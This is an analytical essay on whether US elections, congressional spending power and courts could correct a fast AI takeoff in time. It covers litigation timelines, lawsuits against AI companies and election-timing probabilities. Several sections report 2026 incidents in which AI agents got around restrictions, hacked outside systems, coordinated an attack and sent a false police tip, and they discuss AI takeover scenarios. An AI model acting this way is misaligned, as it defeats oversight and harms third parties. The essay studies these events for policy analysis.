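Under the US Constitution, the government can spend only money that Congress has approved. Opponents of a programme therefore need only one chamber to refuse it money, whereas passing a new AI law takes both chambers and usually the president.

That power works well against a public project. Apollo depended on annual funding from Congress, and NASA cancelled three planned Moon landings in 1970 as its budget shrank. To use the power, though, legislators have to know what they are paying for. During most of the Manhattan Project, only a few members of Congress knew that the money was for an atomic bomb.

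Chan and colleagues report that leading AI companies are now investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan and Apollo programmes combined. Most of this money comes from investors, lenders and customers. Congress could end federal AI contracts, keep AI systems out of government agencies and close public supercomputers to the companies. In July 2025, the Defense Department awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Losing such a contract would hurt a company, but one with tens of billions of dollars from other sources could continue its research.

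Legislators' control over spending would matter much more if the government ran the leading project itself, or if companies came to depend on federal loans or guarantees. Otherwise, legislators can use it mainly as leverage, by refusing to fund the government until the president accepts a law that restricts AI research directly.

Recent shutdowns suggest that this leverage is weak. President Trump demanded money for a border wall in December 2018, and the government partly closed for 35 days before he agreed to reopen it without the money. In October 2025, Senate Democrats withheld their votes to demand an extension of health insurance subsidies. After a 43-day shutdown, they got only the promise of a vote, which they then lost. A demand for AI rules might attract broader support after a visible disaster, but a 43-day shutdown would last more than a third of a four-month takeoff.

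## How quickly can courts stop something?

American courts often take years to decide a hard case, but a judge can issue an order to stop something within hours. In urgent disputes over presidential power, the Supreme Court has issued a final ruling in as little as two months. That is fast enough to intervene in many takeoffs, but only if someone outside the company knows what is happening, has the right to sue and can persuade a judge that the danger is real.

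### The ordinary speed

Half of the civil cases that federal trial courts closed in the year to June 2026 took less than 6.9 months, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. Many of these cases ended early because the parties settled or a judge dismissed the claim. The median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months nationally and 66.4 months in the District of Columbia, where many suits involving the federal government begin.

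The median time for all cases is a poor guide to how long a serious dispute will take, and it can change sharply from one year to the next. A year earlier it was 22.5 months, probably because courts were clearing a backlog. The number of civil cases more than three years old fell from about 261,000 to 124,000 that year.

Of the 355,243 civil cases that federal courts closed in the year to September 2025, only 1,462, or about one in 240, ended at trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. A suit to stop a leading AI company's main business might still end early if a judge dismissed it, but the company would have little reason to settle on the plaintiff's terms.

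The loser can appeal. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* gives a median of 9.9 months from the notice of appeal to the decision in the year to September 2025. A typical case was 33.9 months old by the time of the decision. In the year to June 2026, the median ranged from 5.8 months in the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, to 15.9 months in the Second, which includes New York, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. It was 11.5 months in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California.

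Judges spend only a small part of this time deciding. Mondaq reports that in the Ninth Circuit in 2025, the lawyers' written arguments took a median of 6.7 months, and the judges issued their opinion 1.4 months after hearing the case. Courts can therefore save most of the time by giving lawyers days instead of months to write, as they do in emergencies.

After an appeal, the loser normally has 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to take the case. The Court's term begins on the first Monday in October. The justices hear arguments until about the end of April and usually issue their last decisions by late June or early July. If they accept a case after about the middle of January, they normally hear it in the next term, so the decision may come almost a year and a half later. They accept very few cases. In the term that ended in 2025, they received 3,856 and heard 73, according to Wichita Liberty's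 *2025 Year-End Report on the Federal Judiciary*.

The government's search case against Google shows how long a large technology company can continue a practice before a court stops it. The Justice Department sued in October 2020, arguing that Google illegally protected its monopoly, mainly by paying Apple and other companies to make its search engine the default. The trial began in September 2023. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law and chose the remedies in September 2025, nearly five years after the suit began. Google appealed in January 2026.

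ChatGPT appeared two years into the case. By the time Mehta chose the remedies, AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines, so he extended his ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini app. He also cited the new competition as a reason for restraint and refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. AI had changed enough during the case to alter the outcome, even though AI research was still moving at a human pace.

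### Orders within days

A judge can act before a trial if waiting would make a victory worthless. The quickest tool is a temporary restraining order, which keeps the situation unchanged. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side if sworn evidence clearly shows that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it for another 14.

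A preliminary injunction can last until the end of the case, but the other side gets a chance to argue against it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show four things:

- The plaintiff will probably win the case.
- Without the order, the plaintiff will probably suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair.
- The hardship to the plaintiff outweighs the hardship to the defendant.
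- The order is in the public interest.

Epic Games obtained a restraining order against Apple in August 2020, a week after asking for it. Apple had removed Epic's game Fortnite from its App Store and was threatening to cut off the company's access to software tools. The judge barred Apple from cutting off the tools, which many other developers depended on. But she refused to order Apple to restore Fortnite, because Epic had deliberately broken Apple's rules and could itself end the harm from the removal.

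A suit over an AI takeoff could fail because plaintiffs must show that harm is probable. In *Winter*, environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar, which could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits it was asked to review because a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough, and the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm to whales.

Losing control of AI would be about as irreparable as harm can get, but a plaintiff would have to show that it was likely. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. A judge could find that estimate alarming and still not consider the harm likely. The government could also argue, as the Navy did, that national security outweighs the risk.

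States have their own tests. In California, judges weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning together with the harm each side would suffer while the case is pending, so a very serious harm can make up for a weaker legal case. Vermont's rule on restraining orders is close to the federal one. A man there asked a court to block software updates that he believed would destroy four autonomous AI entities. In an order published by the Vermont Judiciary, the judge noted that injunctions are an extraordinary remedy that courts do not routinely grant unless the right to relief is clear.

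Cost is another obstacle. Private plaintiffs usually have to provide security to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Before halting research worth billions of dollars, a judge could demand a sum no charity could raise.

The losing side can ask a higher court to suspend the order, or to issue one that the first judge refused. At the Supreme Court, an emergency application goes to a single justice, who can decide it alone or refer it to all nine. The justices consider similar questions about who is likely to win and irreparable harm, mostly on written arguments, and they do so all year. On 18 April 2025, lawyers for Venezuelan detainees in Texas asked the Court to stop the government from deporting them. The Court blocked the deportations shortly before 1 a.m. the next day.

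### Four urgent cases against heads of government

Emergency orders only hold a situation in place. A final ruling takes longer, even when everyone agrees that the case is urgent.

| Case | Clock starts | Days to the first ruling against the government | Days to the final ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the UK Parliament, 2019 | Announcement, 28 August | 14 | 27 |
| US steel seizure, 1952 | President's order, 8 April | 21 | 55 |
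| Nixon tapes, 1974 | Subpoena, 18 April | 32 | 97 |
| US tariffs, 2025–26 | Lawsuit, 14 April | 44 | 312 |

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' lawyers went to a judge's home the same night. Another judge refused a restraining order the next day, but on 29 April a third judge, David Pine, granted a preliminary injunction. An appeals court suspended it a day later. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May without waiting for the appeals court to finish, heard it on 12 and 13 May, and ruled against Truman on 2 June. He returned the mills that day.

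The Nixon case also skipped the appeals court. On 18 April 1974, a special prosecutor investigating Watergate obtained a subpoena for 64 of the president's recorded conversations. Nixon refused to hand them over, and a judge ordered him to on 20 May. The Supreme Court accepted the case on 31 May and heard it on 8 July, after its usual summer break would have begun. It ruled unanimously against Nixon on 24 July, and he resigned 16 days later. But the response took much longer if measured from when the public learned of a problem. An aide had revealed the taping system in July 1973, and Nixon had responded to an earlier demand for tapes by having the previous prosecutor fired.

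The tariff case went through every stage, starting in April 2025, when five small businesses challenged tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency powers law. The Court of International Trade, a specialised federal court, ruled for them on 28 May. An appeals court suspended that ruling the next day, then agreed with it three months later. In June, the Supreme Court declined to fast-track a related request to skip the appeals court. It accepted the dispute on 9 September, heard arguments on 5 November, and ruled against Trump on 20 February 2026.

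By the time of the ruling, importers had paid more than $130 billion in tariffs that the president had no authority to impose under the law he used. That same day, Trump announced a new global tariff under a different law.

Britain's Supreme Court was faster than any of these. It ruled on 24 September 2019 that Boris Johnson had unlawfully suspended Parliament, and MPs met again the next day.

In all four cases, the government kept the mills, the tapes or the tariffs, or kept Parliament closed, until the highest court ruled. The last column of the table is therefore closer to the real response time than the one before it. These cases were also unusually easy for courts to decide quickly, because most of the facts were public and the main dispute was about what the law allowed, so judges did not need months of evidence.

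### Who can sue over something secret?

A judge cannot act until someone sues, and in federal court the plaintiff needs standing. Standing requires an injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused, and that a court could remedy. The injury has to be particular to the plaintiff, so a danger that everyone shares is usually a matter for voters and legislators.

Secrecy makes standing much harder to prove. In February 2013, the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their own communications. That June, Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk under a different law. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a customer of the phone company named in the documents,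 sued six days after the first report. An appeals court ruled the programme unlawful in May 2015.

The agency had begun collecting the records in 2001, and secrecy protected the programme for almost 12 years. Once the ACLU knew enough to sue, the appeals court took less than two years to rule on it.

If a company secretly automated its AI research, there would be no obvious plaintiff at first. Customers might notice only that its products were improving, and employees who knew more might not have been injured themselves. A state attorney general can often sue on the public's behalf without such an injury, and can demand documents, but needs some reason to investigate.

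### When a court order is not enough

Judges depend on others to carry out their orders. The marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department, which answers to the president. Truman and Nixon both obeyed the Supreme Court, but compliance can fail in the first few hours after an order. On 15 March 2025, a judge ordered the government to stop deporting Venezuelans under an eighteenth-century wartime law, in a suit filed that same day. Two planes already in the air flew on, and more than a hundred of the deportees were taken to a Salvadoran prison. Government lawyers argued that the order did not cover people who had already left the country.

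A president can also decline to enforce a law that the courts have upheld. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The ban took effect two days later, and Trump took office the day after that. He told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and repeatedly extended the delay. If Congress banned some kinds of AI research and the courts upheld the ban, it would still have little effect unless the president was willing to enforce it.

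Companies that disobey an order risk fines, and their executives can go to jail, but proving disobedience takes time. In September 2021, the judge in Epic's case used California's unfair competition law to order Apple to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Appeals kept that order from taking effect until January 2024. Apple then charged a commission of up to 27 percent on those payments, and in April 2025 the judge found that it had deliberately disobeyed the order.

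Developers could at least see the commission and complain about it. An order against a particular kind of AI research would be harder to police, because the work happens on the company's own computers. A judge could appoint an outside monitor, but the monitor would need the access and skill to tell forbidden research from permitted research.

### Lawsuits to stop AI development

Several plaintiffs have already asked American courts to halt AI development. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court on 1 June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the state's claims referred to a federal law on children's privacy. Florida asked on 10 July for the case to be sent back, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state's lawyers called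 OpenAI's arguments an attempt to delay the case, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in mid-September that the federal judge had agreed with Florida, after the parties had spent at least two months arguing about which court should hear the case.

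On 28 September, Florida applied for an emergency order to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The state's evidence includes several incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked or tried to hack other organisations, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). Florida's lawyers also argued that OpenAI's leaders had publicly endorsed such limits by asking the government to "tie them to the mast".

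The motion was still pending in mid-November, more than six weeks after Florida filed it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). At the same point, the steel seizure case was within days of a final Supreme Court ruling. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models the week before Florida filed the motion, according to Downing's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (2026), so it stopped without a court order.

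Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and a court order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, Claims Journal reports. The order is the only state request aimed directly at the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion.

In the broadest suit, filed on 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. The plaintiffs (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) announced the suit in Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

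Their case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which Epic also used against Apple. The law lets a judge order a company to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post based on the complaint, lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful: self-improving AI, the pursuit of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and the release of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

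The nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's health, safety or property. Courts have traditionally applied this idea to things like polluted rivers and blocked roads, so the nonprofits are asking for a large extension. They have to persuade a judge that public nuisance covers possible future disasters as well as the hacking that has already happened.

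Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. Swenson reports that the nonprofits claim they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but the US Supreme Court rejected one under the federal rules in 2024. The plaintiffs therefore have a better chance of establishing standing in state court.

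As of 13 November, no defendant in the case had responded and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so the first replies are due in mid-December at the earliest. The companies could also try to move the case to federal court, as OpenAI did in Florida. Unless the nonprofits seek and win an interim order, the companies can continue their research while the case proceeds at the usual pace.

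Other plaintiffs, AI users in Florida and California, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow AI development together, arguing that the agreement illegally restrains competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If they win, a court could forbid companies to coordinate a slowdown before any court has ordered one.

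## When does the time for correction begin and end?

The time institutions have to correct a takeoff may be much shorter or much longer than the takeoff. It begins when people outside the company learn what is happening. In 2026, the public often learned of problems inside AI companies more than two months after they occurred. The time ends at the point of no return, which could come before the takeoff finishes or long afterwards. Voters and legislators can also act before a takeoff starts, but little of what they had done by late 2026 would restrict automated AI research.

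Suppose a takeoff lasts a year and the public learns of it after 80 days. If the point of no return comes three months before the takeoff ends, voters, legislators and judges have a little over six months to act. If it comes a year after the takeoff ends, they have about 21 months. California's SB 53 took 12 months from introduction to legal effect, so a law that took as long would come too late in the first case and with nine months to spare in the second.

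### What companies must report about internal use

The first AI systems to automate AI research will probably work inside the companies that built them. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing.

SB 53 covers part of this stage. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But the law does not require them to report the figures that would reveal a takeoff, such as the share of research that AI does. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so voters may never see them.

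Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report:

- the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient, which would help to detect the start of an intelligence explosion
- how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers, which would improve estimates of r
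- how they decide to use AI researchers more widely, how they oversee them, and what incidents these systems cause.

They also suggest that independent evaluators could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work inside the company as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

Some companies already publish figures voluntarily. In September, Anthropic released its August estimate of how much research AI was completing, so the public waited only about a month. But these figures are incomplete and differ between companies, and a company could stop releasing them just as they became alarming.

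Even complete figures might not show exactly when a takeoff began. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that self-improvement will not start at a fixed time on a particular day, though it is still useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun. Outsiders would probably recognise that point only after it had passed.

### How late the public learned in 2026

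The best available evidence on delays comes from incidents where AI agents did things their developers had not intended. In May 2026, OpenAI agents working on a web-search task found a way to write to a largely dormant German wiki. They used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions, and left about 18,000 posts.

According to the timeline in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses reached the wiki on 21 and 22 June, and the agents' activity then died out. This suggests that someone at OpenAI knew about the incident by then. OpenAI left it out of a technical report on 26 August and a reply to members of Congress on 31 August. Outside researchers revealed it on 4 September, 75 days after the first of those visits.

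Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reported that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and kept it secret. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) put the silence at "many months", but the dated events support about two and a half months.

Between 9 and 13 July, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who revealed the wiki incident, doubts that this attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed that incident.

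On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the company discovered the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and informed the public two days later. The police had flagged the tip as spam, but they called the delay "unacceptable".

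Anthropic was unaware of the tip for 72 of those 83 days, whereas OpenAI appears to have known about the wiki for most of the delay. A strict duty to disclose could have shortened OpenAI's silence, but Anthropic would have needed to find the problem sooner.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude gained unauthorised access to an outside system | January | 9 September | About eight months |
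| OpenAI agents took over the wiki | From 24 May | 4 September | 103 days from the first post |
| OpenAI breached an Australian government site | June | Late September | About three months |
| Claude sent the false police tip | 18 July | 9 October | 83 days |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 9–13 July | By 23 July | Two weeks or less |

The January case shows how hard it can be for a company to keep track of its own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed some in which Claude had internet access. Anthropic found the January incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. During a takeoff, a company would have far more AI activity to search.

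Some outsiders learn of an AI incident before others. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the Australian case public, as Zimmermann (2026) reported in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*. Some of Claude's other unintended actions involved American government websites, and *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Anthropic briefed the White House about them. A president who heard of a takeoff before Congress or the public did could act while the other branches were still unaware of it.

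No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, and the most severe within two days. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code OpenAI signed sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived.

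OpenAI has since promised to disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Fried and Sabin (2026) in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*. Complex cases involving other organisations will take longer. These deadlines are voluntary and do not limit how long a problem can go unnoticed.

The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed at the same time dated from the previous October, about 11 months before the disclosure. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six in the last six months, so it may have noticed the October case months after it happened.

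These delays are an imperfect guide to how long a takeoff could stay hidden. They include only incidents that eventually became public, so the true average could be longer. But a company that had automated its research might want to tell investors, and many employees would know, so a takeoff could become public sooner. An 80-day delay would take up about two thirds of a four-month takeoff but only a ninth of a two-year one.

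### What could end the time for correction

People who discuss AI "timelines" often have different events in mind. In the November 2026 post, which he wrote after METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, Mowshowitz lists six:

- the development of an AI system with particular capabilities
- some impact in the physical world
- the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice
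- the moment when AI has taken over AI research and people are effectively out of the loop
- a visible takeover, with AI clearly in charge
- the death of everyone.

After AI took over AI research, people would still control the buildings, the electricity and the police, and a government could still order the AI company to stop. But there is some reason to fear that the time for correction would end then. Chan and colleagues argue that people who no longer do the research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems. AI systems with harmful goals could also corrupt the successors they help to build. If the time for correction did end when AI took over the research, the length of a takeoff would hardly matter, because that point comes near the start.

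In several forecasts the takeoff ends with superintelligence, but the time for correction does not necessarily end then. If a superintelligent system obeyed its developers, and the developers obeyed the law, then at the next election voters could still change how the country used the system. They would lose that chance only if the system, or the people directing it, could ignore or manipulate voters.

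A visible takeover would be easier to recognise, but correction would probably be impossible by then. The group in control might also keep holding elections, as in Hadshar's fictional example.

A comparison with political calendars should therefore end at the point of no return, though nobody can date it in advance. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course. Different institutions could also lose it at different times. For example, a president might start ignoring court orders while voters could still remove them in an election.

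The time for correction could end before the takeoff does, because seizing control may not require superintelligence. A government might turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive military advantage, and a company with secret access to a powerful system might use it to persuade key officials. AI systems might also seize control themselves, and the Hugging Face attack is a warning of this. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the attack with AI agents' cheating six months earlier. Moody quotes her as saying the attack felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover that begins inside the AI company.

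Time for correction could also come after the takeoff ends. Even superintelligent systems may need time for experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval before their abilities give anyone physical or political control. Rivals might catch up in the meantime, which could keep any one group from dominating. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models trail the best private ones by four months. A gap that short offers less protection against domination in a fast takeoff, because at ten times today's pace, four months would contain more than three years of progress.

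Institutions also have to start well before the point of no return. If a law takes a year to pass and come into force, legislators must introduce it at least a year before that point. In a one-year takeoff with the point of no return at its end, that means introducing the law on the first day, when the public might not know that anything has changed.

### Acting before a takeoff starts

Voters and legislators can act before a takeoff begins, which is a serious objection to comparing its length with political calendars at all. Scientists, company leaders and journalists have discussed the danger publicly for years. A country that prepared well, with laws already in force on the first day, could get through a four-month takeoff without needing an election or a new law during it.

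Chan and colleagues accept the premise and recommend making preparations, then activating them as evidence emerges. Some legislators have already acted. California and New York passed AI safety laws in 2025, before any company had automated its research, but complying with these laws costs companies far less than slowing down would.

The White House also acted early, but it created no legal obligation. In September 2026, leaders of the main technology companies signed an agreement to police themselves. President Trump called it a "constitution", and ABC News reported that he described it as "morally binding".

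Voters' priorities may explain why stronger measures are difficult. In polls, most Americans support safety standards for AI, but only 4 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues in July 2026. Legislators can therefore pass AI rules without angering many voters, but few voters are likely to punish them for doing nothing. The public learned of most of the year's incidents after the July poll, so AI may since have become more important to voters.

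Voters can still affect AI policy when they vote on other issues. After the Hugging Face attack, Democratic representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports that Ryan accused the company of refusing to answer and promised hearings if Democrats won the House. Senators from both parties also sent OpenAI questions about the attack, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

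Democrats won the House but will not take control until 3 January 2027, four months after the wiki incident became public. They can then hold the hearings, but the election itself did not limit OpenAI's research.

Voters responded most directly in local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, rejecting AI data centres in 40 of 41. This is good evidence that people will act against the AI industry before a disaster forces them to. But data centres cause problems that residents can easily notice, including noise, water use and pressure on electricity bills. Many people who voted against a data centre may not have thought about self-improving AI, and a change in how a laboratory does its research would cause no such problems to alert them.

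A local measure can bind the officials who issue permits or decide how land is used, but it cannot control what a company does with the chips it already has or stop it from building in another state or country. State legislatures can often override local rules. Because large data centres take a long time to build, refusing one in 2026 might not reduce the supply of computing power until 2028 or later.

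A software intelligence explosion would not need new data centres, so these votes would do little to slow the fastest takeoffs. They could matter more if a shortage of chips for experiments made progress depend on new construction. Enough local refusals might then lengthen a takeoff, but one limited by chip supply would probably already last years and span several elections.

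## Which takeoffs outrun which cycles?

A takeoff shorter than two years can begin and end between two US federal elections. Even if an election falls during the takeoff, it may come before the public knows about the problem, or too late for the winners to change the law. Using Eli Lifland's December 2025 odds and some plausible delays, about 23 percent of takeoffs contain no federal election, and about 55 percent end before voters can use one to bring a new law into force. Both figures depend more on how long people have before the point of no return than on how quickly institutions work.

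### The chance of missing an election

Suppose a takeoff lasts D years, elections come every T years, and the takeoff is equally likely to start at any moment. Then:

chance of no election = 1 − D/T, or zero if D is at least T

For example, a four-month takeoff falls entirely between House elections if it starts in the first 20 months after one, which make up 83 percent of the 24-month cycle. If it starts in the last four months, an election takes place during the takeoff.

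| Length of takeoff | Elections every 2 years (US House) | Every 4 years (US president) | Every 5 years (European Parliament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 83% | 92% | 93% |
| 1 year | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| 3 years | 0% | 25% | 40% |

A one-year takeoff has an even chance of containing a House election. A three-year takeoff always contains one and has an even chance of containing two, but it has a one-in-four chance of containing no presidential election. The last column also applies to Britain if every Parliament runs its full term, though a prime minister can call an election sooner.

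The formula treats the start date as unknown. Anyone who assumes a particular date, such as one in 2027, can look up which elections follow.

It also assumes that early takeoffs last as long as late ones, which may be wrong. In 17 percent of the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, better research taste alone drove progress at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 forecast. The share was 35 percent among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrived in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo was not sure that this link is real. He thought a later takeoff might be extremely fast because companies would have accumulated so many chips by then.

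### Elections that come in time

Voters can use an election to correct a takeoff only if it comes at least L after the takeoff starts, so that they know enough to judge it, and at least R before the takeoff ends, so that the winners have time to act. For example, voters don't yet know about a takeoff that started a week before the election, and if it ends a week after the election, the winners have not taken office.

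Six months is a reasonable value for L. In 2026 the public often learned of incidents at AI companies more than two months after they happened, and candidates would then need time to take positions. R is about 14 months, with two for a new Congress to take office and 12 for a law to pass and take effect, which is how long California's SB 53 took. The election must fall in whatever time remains, so:

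chance of a completed correction = (D − L − R)/T, kept between 0 and 1

In a three-year takeoff, L and R use up 20 of the 36 months, leaving a 16-month period in which a House election would be useful. House elections come every 24 months, so the chance that one falls in that period is 16/24, or two thirds. A takeoff that started in August of an election year would contain two federal elections, both outside that period. The first would come three months in, before most voters understood what was happening. The second would come 27 months in, leaving only nine months to seat a new Congress and pass a law.

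The table gives the chance that a takeoff ends without a completed correction.

| Length of takeoff | If a new Congress is enough | If it takes a new president |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 83% | 92% |
| 3 years | 33% | 67% |
| 4 years | 0% | 42% |
| 5 years | 0% | 17% |

With these delays, a takeoff of 20 months or less never leaves enough time for a useful election, whenever it starts. If a new Congress is enough, a takeoff of 44 months or more always does. If voters also need to replace the president, the takeoff has to last at least 68 months to guarantee a useful election.

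A "completed correction" here means only that the calendar left enough time for one. Voters would still have to elect people who wanted to act, those people would have to agree on a law, and the company would have to obey it. The 2026 midterms gave Democrats both chambers of Congress but left a president who can veto their bills, so the right-hand column may often be more realistic.

### Weighting the lengths by a forecast

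The percentages so far apply to takeoffs of a known length. Combining them into a single figure requires weighting each length by its probability. Lifland's forecast is the most suitable source for those weights because it covers the whole period from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. The calculation divides his odds into three groups and assigns them lengths of six months, two years and five years respectively.

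| Group | Lifland's odds | Length used | No federal election | No completed correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 30% | 6 months | 75% | 100% |
| 1 to 3 years | 30% | 2 years | 0% | 83% |
| Over 3 years | 40% | 5 years | 0% | 0% |
| All takeoffs | 100% | | 23% | 55% |

The 23 percent comes entirely from takeoffs of less than a year, which also contribute 30 of the 55 percentage points in the last column. The other 25 points come from two-year takeoffs, which always contain a federal election, but usually too late to complete a correction before the takeoff ends. Lifland's later median for the same interval was also about two years, so in a typical takeoff under his forecast, Americans would get to vote but would have only a one-in-six chance of completing a correction through that vote.

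Using one length for each group is crude, but it changes the results little. If takeoff lengths were spread evenly within the two shorter groups, about 26 percent of takeoffs would contain no federal election, and about 53 percent would end without a completed correction. Including the few takeoffs that last between 36 and 44 months would raise the second figure slightly.

All these percentages are conditional on a takeoff happening. Someone who puts the chance of a takeoff at 50 percent should halve them, to about 11 and 28 percent.

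### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The faster odds in the third row and the alternative points of no return are hypothetical. If a row moves the point of no return, only elections before the new point count.

| Assumption | No federal election | No completed correction |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 23% | 55% |
| The AI Futures Project's model without Lifland's adjustments (26% under 1 year, 17% from 1 to 3, 57% over 3) | 20% | 40% |
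| Faster odds (50%, 30% and 20%) | 38% | 75% |
| Voters know on the first day (L = 0) | 23% | 48% |
| Voters need a year to find out (L = 12 months) | 23% | 60% |
| The new Congress passes a law in its first month (R = 3 months) | 23% | 41% |
| The law takes two years (R = 26 months) | 23% | 60% |
| Correction requires a new president (T = 4 years) | 41% | 64% |
| The point of no return comes a year after the takeoff ends | 8% | 40% |
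| The point of no return comes halfway through | 41% | 83% |

The position of the point of no return has the largest effect, followed by the probabilities assigned to different takeoff lengths, because both determine how much time people have. The delays L and R matter less because they affect only takeoffs of middling length. Almost no legislature could act within a six-month takeoff, and even a slow legislature could act within a five-year takeoff. If voters knew everything on the first day and a new Congress could change the law as soon as it took office, about 28 percent of takeoffs would still end without a completed correction.

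Readers who assign different odds to the groups can adjust the result. Moving ten percentage points from the longest group to the shortest raises the share with no election by 7.5 points and the share with no completed correction by ten. Moving them to the middle group instead leaves the share with no election unchanged and raises the share with no completed correction by about eight points.

Evidence from November 2026 may justify expecting somewhat shorter takeoffs. Lifland and colleagues cited a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives about a year later if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion. That year includes the time needed to automate AI research, so the takeoff itself would be shorter than a year. But in August the AI Futures Project had added training runs to its model, which slowed the modeled takeoffs, so the December odds are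 not obviously wrong in either direction.

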